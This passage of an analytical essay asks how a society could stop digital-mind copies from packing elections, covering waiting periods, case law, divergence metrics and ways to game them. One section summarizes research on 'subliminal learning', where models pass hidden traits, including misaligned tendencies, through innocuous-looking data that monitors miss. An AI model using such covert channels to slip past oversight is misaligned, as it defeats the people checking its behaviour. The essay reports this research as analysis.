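Her net cost may be far smaller, because the copies can work while they wait. If each copy costs 1,000 a year to run and earns 900, the 21 copies together lose 2,100 a year, or 37,800 over the whole wait. If each earns 1,000 or more, Ada gets her extra votes at no net cost. Hanson expects people to create ems mostly for jobs that produce a few times the cost of their hardware, so copies that cover their own costs could be normal.

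Even copies that run at a loss could be worth the money, since they can vote in every election after the wait. If winning were worth 5,000 a year to Ada, and the copies kept losing 2,100 a year, she would recover the 37,800 lost during the wait about 13 years after they began to vote, ignoring interest. A digital mind that expects to live for centuries might start such a plan even if a human of 50 would not. Ada would have to believe that her side would still be narrowly behind in 18 years, so the plan suits a permanent cause better than a single measure.

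The wait also does little to slow a lineage that keeps growing. If the number of copies doubles every year and none are deleted, only the copies that existed 18 years ago can vote, which is one in 262,144. But the number of voters also doubles every year, so the lineage gains power just as quickly as it would have without the wait, only 18 years later.

Many copies would not live long enough to complete even a short waiting period. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a brief task, with much of the work done by "spurs", which begin and end within a working day.

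### Comparing a copy with a child

In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter who would rather have copies share their original's vote proposed a test for any rule of this kind. The commenter argued that vote-packing returns if someone can produce a new voter significantly faster, more cheaply or more predictably than by having a child and raising it to share their politics. The test covers both copies that have diverged and new minds that an AI generates from scratch. The commenter did not think the law needs to ban such methods, as long as they are slow, expensive and uncertain enough.

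The "or" makes the test too strict. A machine that produced adult voters in minutes, with opinions nobody could predict, would be much faster than parenthood but would not help anyone pack an election. Ada cares about the cost of each vote she adds to her margin, which is the cost of a new voter divided by *r*, and how long she has to wait for it.

Predictability matters less on this measure than speed and cost. If *r* is about 0.7 for children, a perfectly loyal copy that cost as much as a child and took as long to qualify would add only about 1.4 times as many votes for the same money. A copy's advantages in speed and cost have no such limit. An 18-year calendar wait would remove the advantage in speed, but the copy would still be cheaper, because a copied adult can earn a living from its first day and a child cannot. A fee that Ada paid in advance could offset the difference in cost without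 burdening her copies.

The commenter chose human reproduction as the standard partly to avoid creating successors that could easily outcompete biological humans. That aim may not persuade anyone who thinks a mind's origin makes no difference to its status, so the main argument for holding copies to the human pace is the danger of vote-packing.

### What courts accept as a reason for delay

States have also made human newcomers wait to vote. Tennessee once required voters to have lived in the state for a year and in their county for three months. James Blumstein moved to Nashville in June 1970 to teach law, tried to register on 1 July, and sued when the county registrar refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both requirements in *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972) because Tennessee had not shown, as it had to, that the wait was necessary to promote a compelling interest.

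Tennessee argued that the wait prevented "colonization", in which outsiders enter a state temporarily and pretend to live there to swing an election. The Court agreed that preventing such fraud was a compelling aim, but thought that 30 days gave officials ample time to check who really lived there. It added that anyone willing to lie about living in Tennessee would also lie about how long they had been there. Tennessee's defenders could reply that few impostors would stay for months just to vote. The Court answered that few would acquire a home, a car registration or a driving licence either, so officials could look for those instead.

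This reasoning gives some support to making copies wait about a month before voting, while officials check when each one started and whether it has a job or a long lease on a server. But Ada's copies exist and live where they say they do, so they are not impostors. A state would have to argue that creating voters on demand is as serious an evil as fraud, a question that was not before the Court.

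A waiting period meant to let a copy's opinions diverge from its original's would be much harder to defend. Tennessee also claimed that its rule gave newcomers time to develop a common interest with the community. The Court replied that a state may not deny people the vote because of how they may use it. A state that makes a copy wait because it will probably agree with its original seems to be doing that. The state could answer that it objects to one person's power to multiply an opinion at will, not to the opinion itself, and that it delays all copies equally, whatever their politics.

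That answer does not address the Court's other objection, that the rule was too crude. Tennessee's waiting period excluded well-informed newcomers while letting long-term residents vote even if they knew nothing about the issues. A waiting period for copies would be crude in the same way, because a copy that changed its mind on its first day would still have to wait, while one that had not changed in 18 years could vote.

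Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He thought it no more unequal to make newcomers wait a year than to make children wait 18, since any such line excludes some informed people. By his reasoning, a legislature could require every voter, born or copied, to have existed for 18 years. The majority noted that a minimum age for drivers raises a different question from a penalty on newcomers, because all residents must meet the minimum age. But a copied adult is already competent, so the state would need a reason other than incompetence to apply the limit to it. The state might instead delay the copy's citizenship, as it does for immigrants, since the decision protected citizens' voting rights without settling who can become a citizen.

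Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result in *Dunn v. Blumstein*, but asked whether, if a 30-day wait was acceptable, a wait of 35, 45 or 75 days would be too. A kilo-em, an emulated mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human one, would experience 30 days as about 82 years.

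## How could divergence between copies be measured?

A waiting period measures only how long a copy has existed, whereas a divergence test would check whether it has changed. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* mentioned requiring "a percentage of divergence" but dismissed the idea as too easy to hack, and nobody asked what the percentage would measure. It could measure change in a copy's memories, stored state, behaviour, or values and votes. Officials could test any of these, but they might get opposite answers about whether the same copy has diverged.

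### Memories formed since copying

The simplest measure is the share of a copy's memories that it has formed since copying. Suppose that memories build up at a steady rate and never fade. If a mind was *a* subjective years old at copying, and the copy has lived *t* subjective years since then, the share is

*M* = *t* / (*a* + *t*).

If Ada copies herself at 40, *M* is 2.4% after one year, 31% after 18 years and 50% after 40 years. A copy of a five-year-old mind would reach 50% in five years. A threshold for *M* would therefore make copies of older minds wait longer to vote, even if they changed just as fast.

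*M* also does not depend on what the new memories are about. Two Adas who do the same job and read the same news form separate memories of nearly the same things. A bereavement may change a copy more than a year of routine work does, but the bereavement adds very little to the total.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup made five months earlier. She has lost those months of her life and must retake her knitting course. If her last backup dated from age five, the new Shriya would be nothing like the old one. Schwitzgebel asks how much divergence in "personality, values, memories, habits, and skills" would change how others should treat her, and thinks it is a matter of degree. Memory is only one of these traits, and a copy could gain many memories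 without much change in the others.

### Distance between stored states

The state of a digital mind is a long list of numbers. In an artificial neural network, many of them are weights, which determine how strongly one unit influences another. If the original's numbers are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and the copy's are *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the relative distance between them is

*D* = √Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / √Σ*a*ᵢ².

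*D* is 0 at the moment of copying. It usually grows as the two minds learn different things, but it can be large even when they behave identically. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units of the same type, one with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other with weights of 5 and 3. If the two units are swapped in one copy, its outputs stay the same because it adds the same two contributions in a different order, but *D* rises to √26/√39, or about 0.82.

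Separately trained networks can learn the same task with different weights, partly because units that do similar jobs can end up in different places. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compared two networks that had learned the same task to about 99% accuracy and found that their weights differed considerably. Copies would have less of this problem because their units start in the same places. But a copy's weights could still drift in ways that never affect a decision, while a small change to a few influential weights could reverse its opinion on a tax.

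Researchers also compare representations, which are the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside a network. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed simple two-layer networks and simulated more complicated ones. They found that two networks can have similar representations but compute different things, or compute the same thing with different representations. Networks that had to keep working when their weights were slightly disturbed could vary much less, so the mismatch may be smaller in minds that tolerate noise. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, concludes that a clear difference in behaviour generally implies a difference in representation somewhere, but not the reverse.

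Weights are more useful for establishing ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models began training from independent random weights. The tests correctly identified every pair with a shared origin among all 210 pairs of 21 publicly available models, and they still worked after one model had been trained much further. An electoral office could use similar tests to find out who belongs to a lineage. But a test that still detects common origin after years of learning would not help the office decide whether a copy has become different enough to vote.

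### Differences in behaviour

An examiner could instead put the same questions to the original and the copy. The share of matching answers is misleading by itself, because two minds that say yes to almost everything will agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed share of matching answers and *E* is the share expected by chance, given how often each mind says yes, then

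κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Suppose Ada and a copy agree on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If each says yes to 50, the agreement expected by chance (*E*) is 0.5 and Cohen's κ is 0.8. If each says yes to 95, *E* is 0.905 and κ is about −0.05, because 90% agreement is slightly less than chance would produce.

Kappa uses only the answers given, so it doesn't measure how confident a mind is in its answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two AI models choosing between two options. If one model gives the options probabilities of 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their preferred answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. If one gives them 99% and 1% and the other 51% and 49%, they prefer the same answer with very different confidence.

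Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the full probabilities. Let *P* and *Q* be the answer distributions of the original and the copy, and let *R* be the average of the two. The divergence is

*J* = *H*(*R*) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)],

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ*p* log₂ *p*. *J* is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if the two minds never give the same answer. It is about 0.0003 for the nearly identical pair and 0.27 for the pair with different confidence. An examiner would have to calculate it for each question and then take the average. Two minds that each say yes to half the questions have the same overall mix of answers, even if they disagree about every one.

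Both measures depend on what the examiner asks. A copy that retrains as a bridge engineer may answer thousands of technical questions differently from Ada and still vote as she does. Two minds can also give the same answers for different reasons, then disagree on a new question where those reasons lead to different answers.

### Differences in votes

Vote-packing depends on how copies vote, so vote correlation is the measure closest to the problem. To calculate it, record each yes as 1 and each no as 0 over many issues. Let *u* and *v* be the shares of issues on which Ada and her copy vote yes, and *w* the share on which both do. Then

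*r* = (*w* − *uv*) / √[*u*(1 − *u*)*v*(1 − *v*)].

If a mind and its copy each vote yes half the time, the correlation *r* between their votes is twice the share of matching votes, minus 1. *r* equals kappa when the two vote yes equally often, but the measures can differ otherwise. If Ada supports 50 of 100 measures and her copy supports only 20 of those 50 and no others, *r* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4.

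Vote correlation gives a vote on parking fees the same weight as a vote on whether originals may delete their copies. It also doesn't measure whether two minds share values. Ada and her copy may both want a clean river but vote differently because only one of them expects the measure to work. Someone who thinks a copy earns its vote by becoming its own person might consider this a small difference, but the two votes still count on opposite sides.

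Measures of divergence can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Ada is 30 when she makes two copies of herself. One spends 30 years on a research ship and comes back with new skills, new friends and the same politics. The other reads some leaked documents in its first week and loses all trust in Ada's party. Ada and her copies each vote yes on 50 of 100 ballot measures.

| Measure | Copy after 30 years at sea | Copy after one week |
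|---|---|---|
| Memories formed since copying | 50% | 0.06% |
| Relative distance between stored states | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Votes that match Ada's | 98 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Vote correlation with Ada | 0.96 | 0 |

A test based on memories or stored state would give the vote to the sailor, who adds almost a full vote to Ada's side, and refuse it to the second copy, which adds nothing on average. A test based on votes would do the opposite, excluding the sailor despite half a lifetime apart from Ada. Political conversions as fast as the second copy's are presumably rare, but many humans live long lives without changing much politically.

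### How many independent voters is a lineage worth?

Vote correlation also allows a calculation for a whole lineage. Treat the votes of *n* copies as numbers that each have variance σ² and suppose that every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

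The average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For Ada and 100 copies, *n* is 101. The effective number is about 1.1 if *r* is 0.9, 2.0 if *r* is 0.5 and 9.2 if *r* is 0.1. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million copies count as no more than two independent voters. If the correlations differ between pairs, their average replaces *r*.

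Survey statisticians have long used this formula, usually named after Leslie Kish, because interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers. It is useful for the same reason in elections meant to find the best option. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that there is little point in adding voters whose votes are highly correlated.

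However, vote correlation can make good independent judges look redundant. Suppose 101 unrelated citizens each choose the better option 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them vote the same way on 68% of measures, because both usually respond to the merits. If yes is the better answer half the time, their vote correlation is 0.36, and the formula reduces the 101 to 2.7 voters, even though their majority would almost never be wrong. To measure the evidence they provide, an official would need the correlation between their mistakes, but nobody has a record of which votes were mistakes.

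Even a perfect measure of evidence would not determine what anyone is owed. A bill to delete Ada and all 100 copies would kill 101 minds, however strongly their votes correlate. No one would cut a human party with a million supporters to two votes because their votes correlate at 0.5. And since *m* is a total for the group, it doesn't show how to divide votes among the members.

Schwitzgebel writes in *New in Draft*, a post about an article on unhumanlike AI, that ethical systems based on individual rights need stable, countable persons. He calls minds that divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters." The effective number is not a count of persons, because it rises from 2.0 to 9.2 when the correlation in a lineage of 101 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though nobody has joined or left.

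### What researchers have measured in AI models

No emulations exist to test, but researchers have applied the same formula to AI models. One model answering a question many times is the closest case to a set of new copies. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, ran three language models up to 32 times on each of 500 school mathematics problems and recorded which runs were correct. Each run started from the same weights and instructions and differed only through random choices of words. For one model, a majority vote among 32 runs reached 81.9% accuracy. It would have reached nearly 100% if the runs had been independent, but they tended to fail on the same problems.

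Other studies examined panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to classify how the two sentences in a pair relate, using 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had labelled. *SynthAVE* (2026) similarly analysed 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product descriptions, as did *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) with ten models that chose the better of two responses.

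| Study | Votes | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 32 runs of one model | about 0.45 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The correlations are between mistakes or correct answers, so they avoid the problem with the 101 good judges. They are also well above zero for models from different companies. Kohli estimated that panels of ten humans would provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of items.

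Common origin adds to the correlation, but the size of the effect varies. In *SynthAVE*, mistakes correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's main dataset, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, but each of the three most similar pairs came from two different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that a shared developer or basic design was associated with more agreement on wrong answers. But on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions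 that both got wrong.

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group, using a measure they devised called CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but it uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes of certain questions during training, which would distort these correlations.

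High similarity is therefore poor evidence that two minds are copies. A divergence test would have to establish ancestry separately, or it would exclude unrelated minds that had read the same books. The studies are less informative about how copies diverge. No memories carried over between the repeated runs, so they resemble newly made copies, while models from different companies never shared a past. A useful experiment would start several agents from one model, let them work and learn separately for months, and question them at intervals about issues with no correct answer.

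Yu and colleagues also varied the circumstances of each run by giving it a differently structured set of instructions, such as to estimate an answer instead of using algebra. Across five models and twelve sets of questions, this reduced the correlation in 55 of 60 cases, by 16% on average. If assigning copies to different tasks affected their votes in the same way, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to about 0.5, and the most a lineage could be worth would rise only slightly, from 1.7 independent voters to 2.0.

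### Choosing a threshold

A divergence test needs a baseline for comparison, such as the original at the moment of copying or the original today. If a scandal turns Ada, the original, and all her copies against the same party, each copy would pass a comparison with the earlier Ada even though she and her copies still vote as a bloc. If Ada changes her mind and a copy doesn't, the copy would pass a comparison with the present Ada without having changed at all.

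To prevent vote-packing, it is better to compare a copy with the present Ada than with the earlier one. This is impossible if Ada has died or merged, however, and the comparison should include the other copies, since all 21 might drift away from her together. Comparing all 22 minds with each other means comparing 231 pairs. If officials instead compared a copy with the earlier Ada, they would have to run her backup to learn how she would answer a new question, which would create another copy of her.

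The choice of questions can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose Ada and a copy agree on 25 of 50 disputed questions, and their correlation is 0. The examiner then adds 50 questions on which the whole community agrees, answering yes to half and no to half. The two now match on 75 of 100 questions, and their correlation is 0.5. An examiner could use only disputed questions, but would need many of them. With 100 evenly split questions, a copy whose true correlation with Ada is 0.1 could easily score anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Narrowing that range to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,500 questions. Real ballots would be more convincing than a questionnaire, but a new copy hasn't cast any, and Ada's are secret.

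A similarity cut-off has to be judged against a baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while responses paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to this baseline because responses to different requests are bound to look different. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained, but a score above 0.8 was much weaker evidence of sameness than it had seemed.

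A test for copies would need at least two such comparisons: how often Ada agrees with herself, and how often close human relatives vote alike. In the mathematics study, repeated runs from identical states correlated at only about 0.5, so a copy whose answers are partly random might fall below a cut-off of 0.6, and count as divergent, within its first minute. The survey of American parents and teenagers implied a correlation of about 0.7 in party leaning, so a cut-off of 0.5 would require copies to differ more than many human family members do.

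Any single cut-off also gives a full vote to a copy scoring just below it and none to a copy scoring just above. If the limit were 0.5 and all of Ada's copies scored 0.49, each would add about half a vote to her margin, so 41 of them would on average overcome her deficit of 20.

Whoever sets these terms can influence the result. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* argued that if a government dictates how copies must differ from their originals, so that they will vote differently, it might as well skip the vote and set the policy itself. That objection is too strong for a test that measures only distance, since a copy could pass by moving in any political direction. But a government that fears Ada's party could fill the questionnaire with subjects on which her copies still agree with her. An independent commission could reduce this risk by fixing the cut-off before the copies exist and drawing the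 questions at random from past ballots. It should be careful about using AI examiners, because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.

Even with an honest commission, a test based on vote correlation would openly deny copies the vote because of how they may use it, which the U.S. Supreme Court objected to in the Tennessee case. A test based on memories or stored state avoids this objection, but it would let the loyal sailor vote and exclude the copy that broke with Ada in a week.

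## How could a divergence test be gamed?

The commenter on *Ideas wanted* who thought a required percentage of divergence "would be too easy to hack" gave no reason. One possible reason is that an electoral office cannot directly observe whether a copy has become politically independent, so it measures something related and passes every copy that scores above a threshold. Ada, who wants 21 extra votes, needs copies that pass and still vote with her. Because she makes the copies, she can look for ways to raise their scores without losing their votes.

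### Goodhart's law

Gaming a divergence test is a case of Goodhart's law. The popular version of the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal *G* but can only observe a proxy *M*, and who permits whatever scores at least *c* on *M*. In a divergence test, *G* is the independence of a copy's vote and *M* is the copy's score on the test. The paper distinguishes four ways *M* can stop tracking *G*.

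The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur without cheating. Any imperfect measure contains error, and extreme scores tend to include large errors in the same direction. Suppose copies' true vote correlations with Ada average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a 100-question test has an error with a standard deviation of 0.08. If both are normally distributed, copies that score 0.4 have a true correlation of about 0.48 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems the easiest variant to beat, because a regulator who knows the size of the error can allow for it. The office would have to require a score of about 0.27 to get an average true correlation of 0.4.

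In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. Among copies that lead ordinary lives, those with more new memories may well vote more independently. But a copy that spends 40 subjective years memorising railway timetables would score extremely high on new memories without having any particular reason to rethink its politics.

The causal variant comes from the regulator's own intervention. If copies that change trades tend to change their politics, the regulator might assign every copy to a new trade. But the copies that changed trades voluntarily may have done so because their outlook had already changed, in which case assigning trades would not have the same effect on politics.

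Ada's plan is an example of the adversarial variant, in which someone with other goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of this variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it. In their model, the regulator's score is the goal plus an irrelevant quantity *X*. For a divergence test, *X* could be any difference that doesn't affect votes. *X* may be unrelated to loyalty across all the copies Ada could make. But if she submits only loyal copies with a high *X*, the copies that the office scores highly will be loyal.

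El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. A test that compares stored state seems vulnerable to the strong form, because some changes to a mind's file greatly increase the measured distance without affecting behaviour. A stricter threshold could then exclude copies that had changed through experience while admitting copies that Ada had altered to pass the test.

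### Differences that do not affect the vote

If the copy is an artificial neural network, Ada can defeat a test of stored state by shuffling units of the same type, which doesn't change the copy's answers. If the weights average about zero, a thorough shuffle raises the relative distance *D* to about √2 (1.41), which is typical of two unrelated networks with weights of similar size. The office could match corresponding units before comparing them. But in many networks Ada could then double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out, which also leaves the answers unchanged.

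A memory test takes longer to defeat. If Ada is 40, a copy needs 40 subjective years before half its memories are new, so running 21 copies separately would take 840 subjective years of computing in total. She can avoid most of that computing by running one copy for 40 years and then copying it 20 times. All 21 would differ enough from Ada to pass, although they would be identical to each other. To catch this, the office has to compare every pair in the lineage.

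For a test of general behaviour, Ada could give her copies new hobbies and professions and leave their politics alone.

A test based on vote correlation is harder to pass with irrelevant changes, but it weights all issues equally, even though Ada cares about some more than others. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and she and a copy each vote yes on half of 100 measures. The copy passes if its votes match hers on no more than 75 measures, so it can support her on the 75 she cares about most and oppose her on the other 25. If she cares only about the river, her copies can always vote with her on that measure and toss a coin on the other 99. Each copy's expected correlation with her is then 0.01, but she still gets all 21 votes on the river.

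The office could look at each measure separately. If 21 independent voters were each equally likely to vote either way, the chance of all of them siding with Ada on the river would be about one in two million, so a unanimous group would look suspicious. But the office would have to ask the copies how they plan to vote on a live issue, and then deny them the vote because of their answer. The copies could also lie, just as they could on tests of shared values.

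### Keeping only the loyal variants

Ada can game the test without knowing how to design a copy that will pass. She can make random changes to many copies, test them privately, and register only those that pass and support her. Suppose 2% of the variants pass, and half of those support her on the river. She can then use one variant in 100, so she needs about 2,100 variants on average to get 21 votes. To be 95% sure of getting enough, she would have to make about 2,900 at once.

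About 42 of the 2,100 variants pass the test, and they split evenly on the river. If Ada registered all 42, they would add nothing to her margin on average, and the test would have worked as intended. But if she registers only the 21 supporters, she gets the whole bloc, even though the office scored every variant correctly. This strategy can defeat any of the measures, as long as some variants pass while keeping the opinion she wants.

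At one hour per variant, the search takes about 88 days on one machine running at human speed, but only a little over two hours on 1,000 such machines.

Ada discards the other 2,079 variants. Each one remembers being Ada, and if copies have the same moral status as their originals, deleting them kills 2,079 people to gain 21 votes. About 21 of the discarded variants could have qualified to vote, and she deletes those because they disagree with her. Every variant remembers agreeing to the plan, but that consent is a poor justification for ending its life, because the random changes may have altered its view of the plan as well as its view of the river.

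Pausing the variants avoids deletion, but leaves them as backups with no assurance that anyone will start them again. If the law required Ada to keep them running, she would have to support 2,100 minds instead of 21, so protecting the copies would also make this kind of vote-packing much more expensive. That obstacle would disappear if Ada learned to predict from a stored file how a variant would answer, because she could then search through files without starting any minds.

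### Converging after the test

A copy could also genuinely diverge, qualify, and then return to Ada's opinions. She might restore its political views from a backup or partly merge it with herself. A full merger would leave one mind with one claim to a vote, so she would have to wait until after the election or keep the copies separate enough to stay on the roll. If the office tests each copy only once, it cannot detect these later changes, whichever measure it uses.

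If officials monitored the lineage for attempts to bring the copies back into line, Ada would need to influence the copies in a way that looked innocent. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar effect in language models, where one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. In the main experiment, described more fully in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not in the right format, then trained a "student" that had started as the same model on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

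A teacher model trained to write insecure code also passed on harmful tendencies through the numbers it generated. The student model trained on those numbers gave misaligned answers, such as endorsements of violence, to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of the control teachers. Human readers and AI judges could not reliably find references to the traits in the data. Showing a model the numbers without training it on them had no effect.

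Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally required the teacher and student to have started from the same model. They also considered a teacher and student with the same starting weights, where the teacher takes one small training step. They proved that if the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data, that step does not go against the teacher's change and almost always goes partly in the same direction. Copies of a digital mind start with identical states, so if they learn in a similar way to these models, they might be unusually good at influencing each other like this. Ada could send her copies messages that looked like accounts or weather readings, and officials who read every message might find nothing political.

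Later results are mixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer with full training, even between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. Shared origin still mattered in their tests with numbers. In one family of small models, 97% of students with a teacher from the same model came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next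 word, teachers from the same model had no consistent advantage. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families.

The effect can also be imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed preferences similar to the teacher's but not identical to it. A copy meant to support one river measure might instead develop a general fondness for fishing. Nief and colleagues found that a model trained to favour wolves mentioned them in up to 50% of its answers when the introductory text matched the text used in training, but in at most 13% without any introductory text. They took this as a sign that the channel is fragile, but this dependence on context could help Ada if her copies' loyalty showed in familiar surroundings and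 not during the test.

None of these experiments involved an emulation, or a political opinion that a mind had formed over years. They also required someone to retrain the student, and nobody knows whether an emulation would learn similarly from its relatives' number sequences. If it did, honest copies would have a problem too, because colleagues from one lineage who learned from each other's work could become more alike again without planning to.

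### What the defences cost

Secret questions make it harder for Ada to select variants in advance. She would have to write an imitation test, and if 80% of the variants that pass it also pass the real one, she needs to submit about 26 loyal candidates instead of 21, an increase of only a quarter. Each official result also helps her improve the imitation. Secrecy prevents a rejected copy from showing that the questions were unfair, and the public from seeing whether the government chose subjects that favour its supporters. The office could publish its questions after each election and write new ones, but Ada could study the published questions too.

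Retesting catches copies that converge after they qualify. It has to happen close to the election, since otherwise Ada can bring her copies back into line between the last test and the vote. But retesting also means that a copy can lose its vote by coming to agree with a relative, a risk that a human citizen doesn't run when she reconciles with her sister and joins her party. Even a copy that never changes may fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each annual test, and the errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years.

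Inspecting a copy's internal state could reveal changes that its answers conceal. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations monitor models' internal mechanisms and the origins of models and data, as well as behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies subliminally acquired traits directly from the changes to a model's weights, without access to the training data. An electoral office that could reliably identify acquired political opinions this way would have a strong defence, but it could also predict how each copy would vote, so copies would effectively lose the secret ballot. A log of when someone copied, restored or retrained a mind would be less intrusive and would reveal many attempts at convergence. Somebody would still have to ensure that the log covered private computers.

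The law could penalize Ada instead of burdening her copies. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested that anyone who makes an illegal clone should have to give the clone their property and legal rights. Someone else replied that ems have no reason to care more about the original than the copy, which would make the transfer a weak deterrent. A third participant asked what would happen with 100 clones, since each one's share might be too small to live on. A fine paid to the state avoids those problems, but a court would have to distinguish Ada's plan from the lawful creation of 21 colleagues. If she had privately tested thousands of variants, that would be good evidence of her intention. If courts convict too easily without such evidence, they will discourage people from making copies for ordinary work.

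### What voting theory proves about extra identities

Instead of examining copies, a community could count votes so that extra voters give no advantage. Researchers have studied this for online elections, where one person can open several accounts. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer calls a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from casting additional votes, whether or not those votes are identical, and anonymity-proof if, in addition, nobody ever benefits from abstaining.

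Conitzer identified every anonymity-proof rule that treats all the alternatives alike. Each such rule picks an alternative at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

Under such a rule, Ada's 21 copies would have no effect, because her community already disagrees about the river. But a majority of 999 to 1 would have no effect either. Nobody can tell from the ballots alone whether 21 votes came from copies or from unrelated citizens who share an opinion, so a rule that fully protects against the copies also makes the citizens' votes useless.

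Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, avoid this result by giving the status quo a special position. Their subject is "sybils", meaning fake or duplicate identities. A rule is safe if sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and live if the genuine voters can still change it when the sybils object. Let σ be the sybils' share of all voters. In the worst case for safety, every sybil and just under half of the genuine voters support a proposal, which gives it almost

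σ + (1 − σ)/2 = ½ + σ/2

of the vote. The proposal should therefore need more than that share to pass.

In Ada's community, the 21 copies make up about 2% of 1,021 voters, so the river measure would need more than 521 votes to pass. With 511, it would fail. If 501 of the original 1,000 voters had supported it, the copies would have raised the total to 522 and it would have passed, as it would have without them. The office needs to know only how many voters are copies, not which ones.

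The rule's protection against unwanted change also makes wanted change harder to pass. If all the copies oppose a proposal, it needs 522 supporters among the other 1,000 voters. Once copies make up a third of the electorate, they can block a change that everyone else supports. Ada could reach that share with 500 copies, so someone who prefers the status quo can still benefit from vote-packing.

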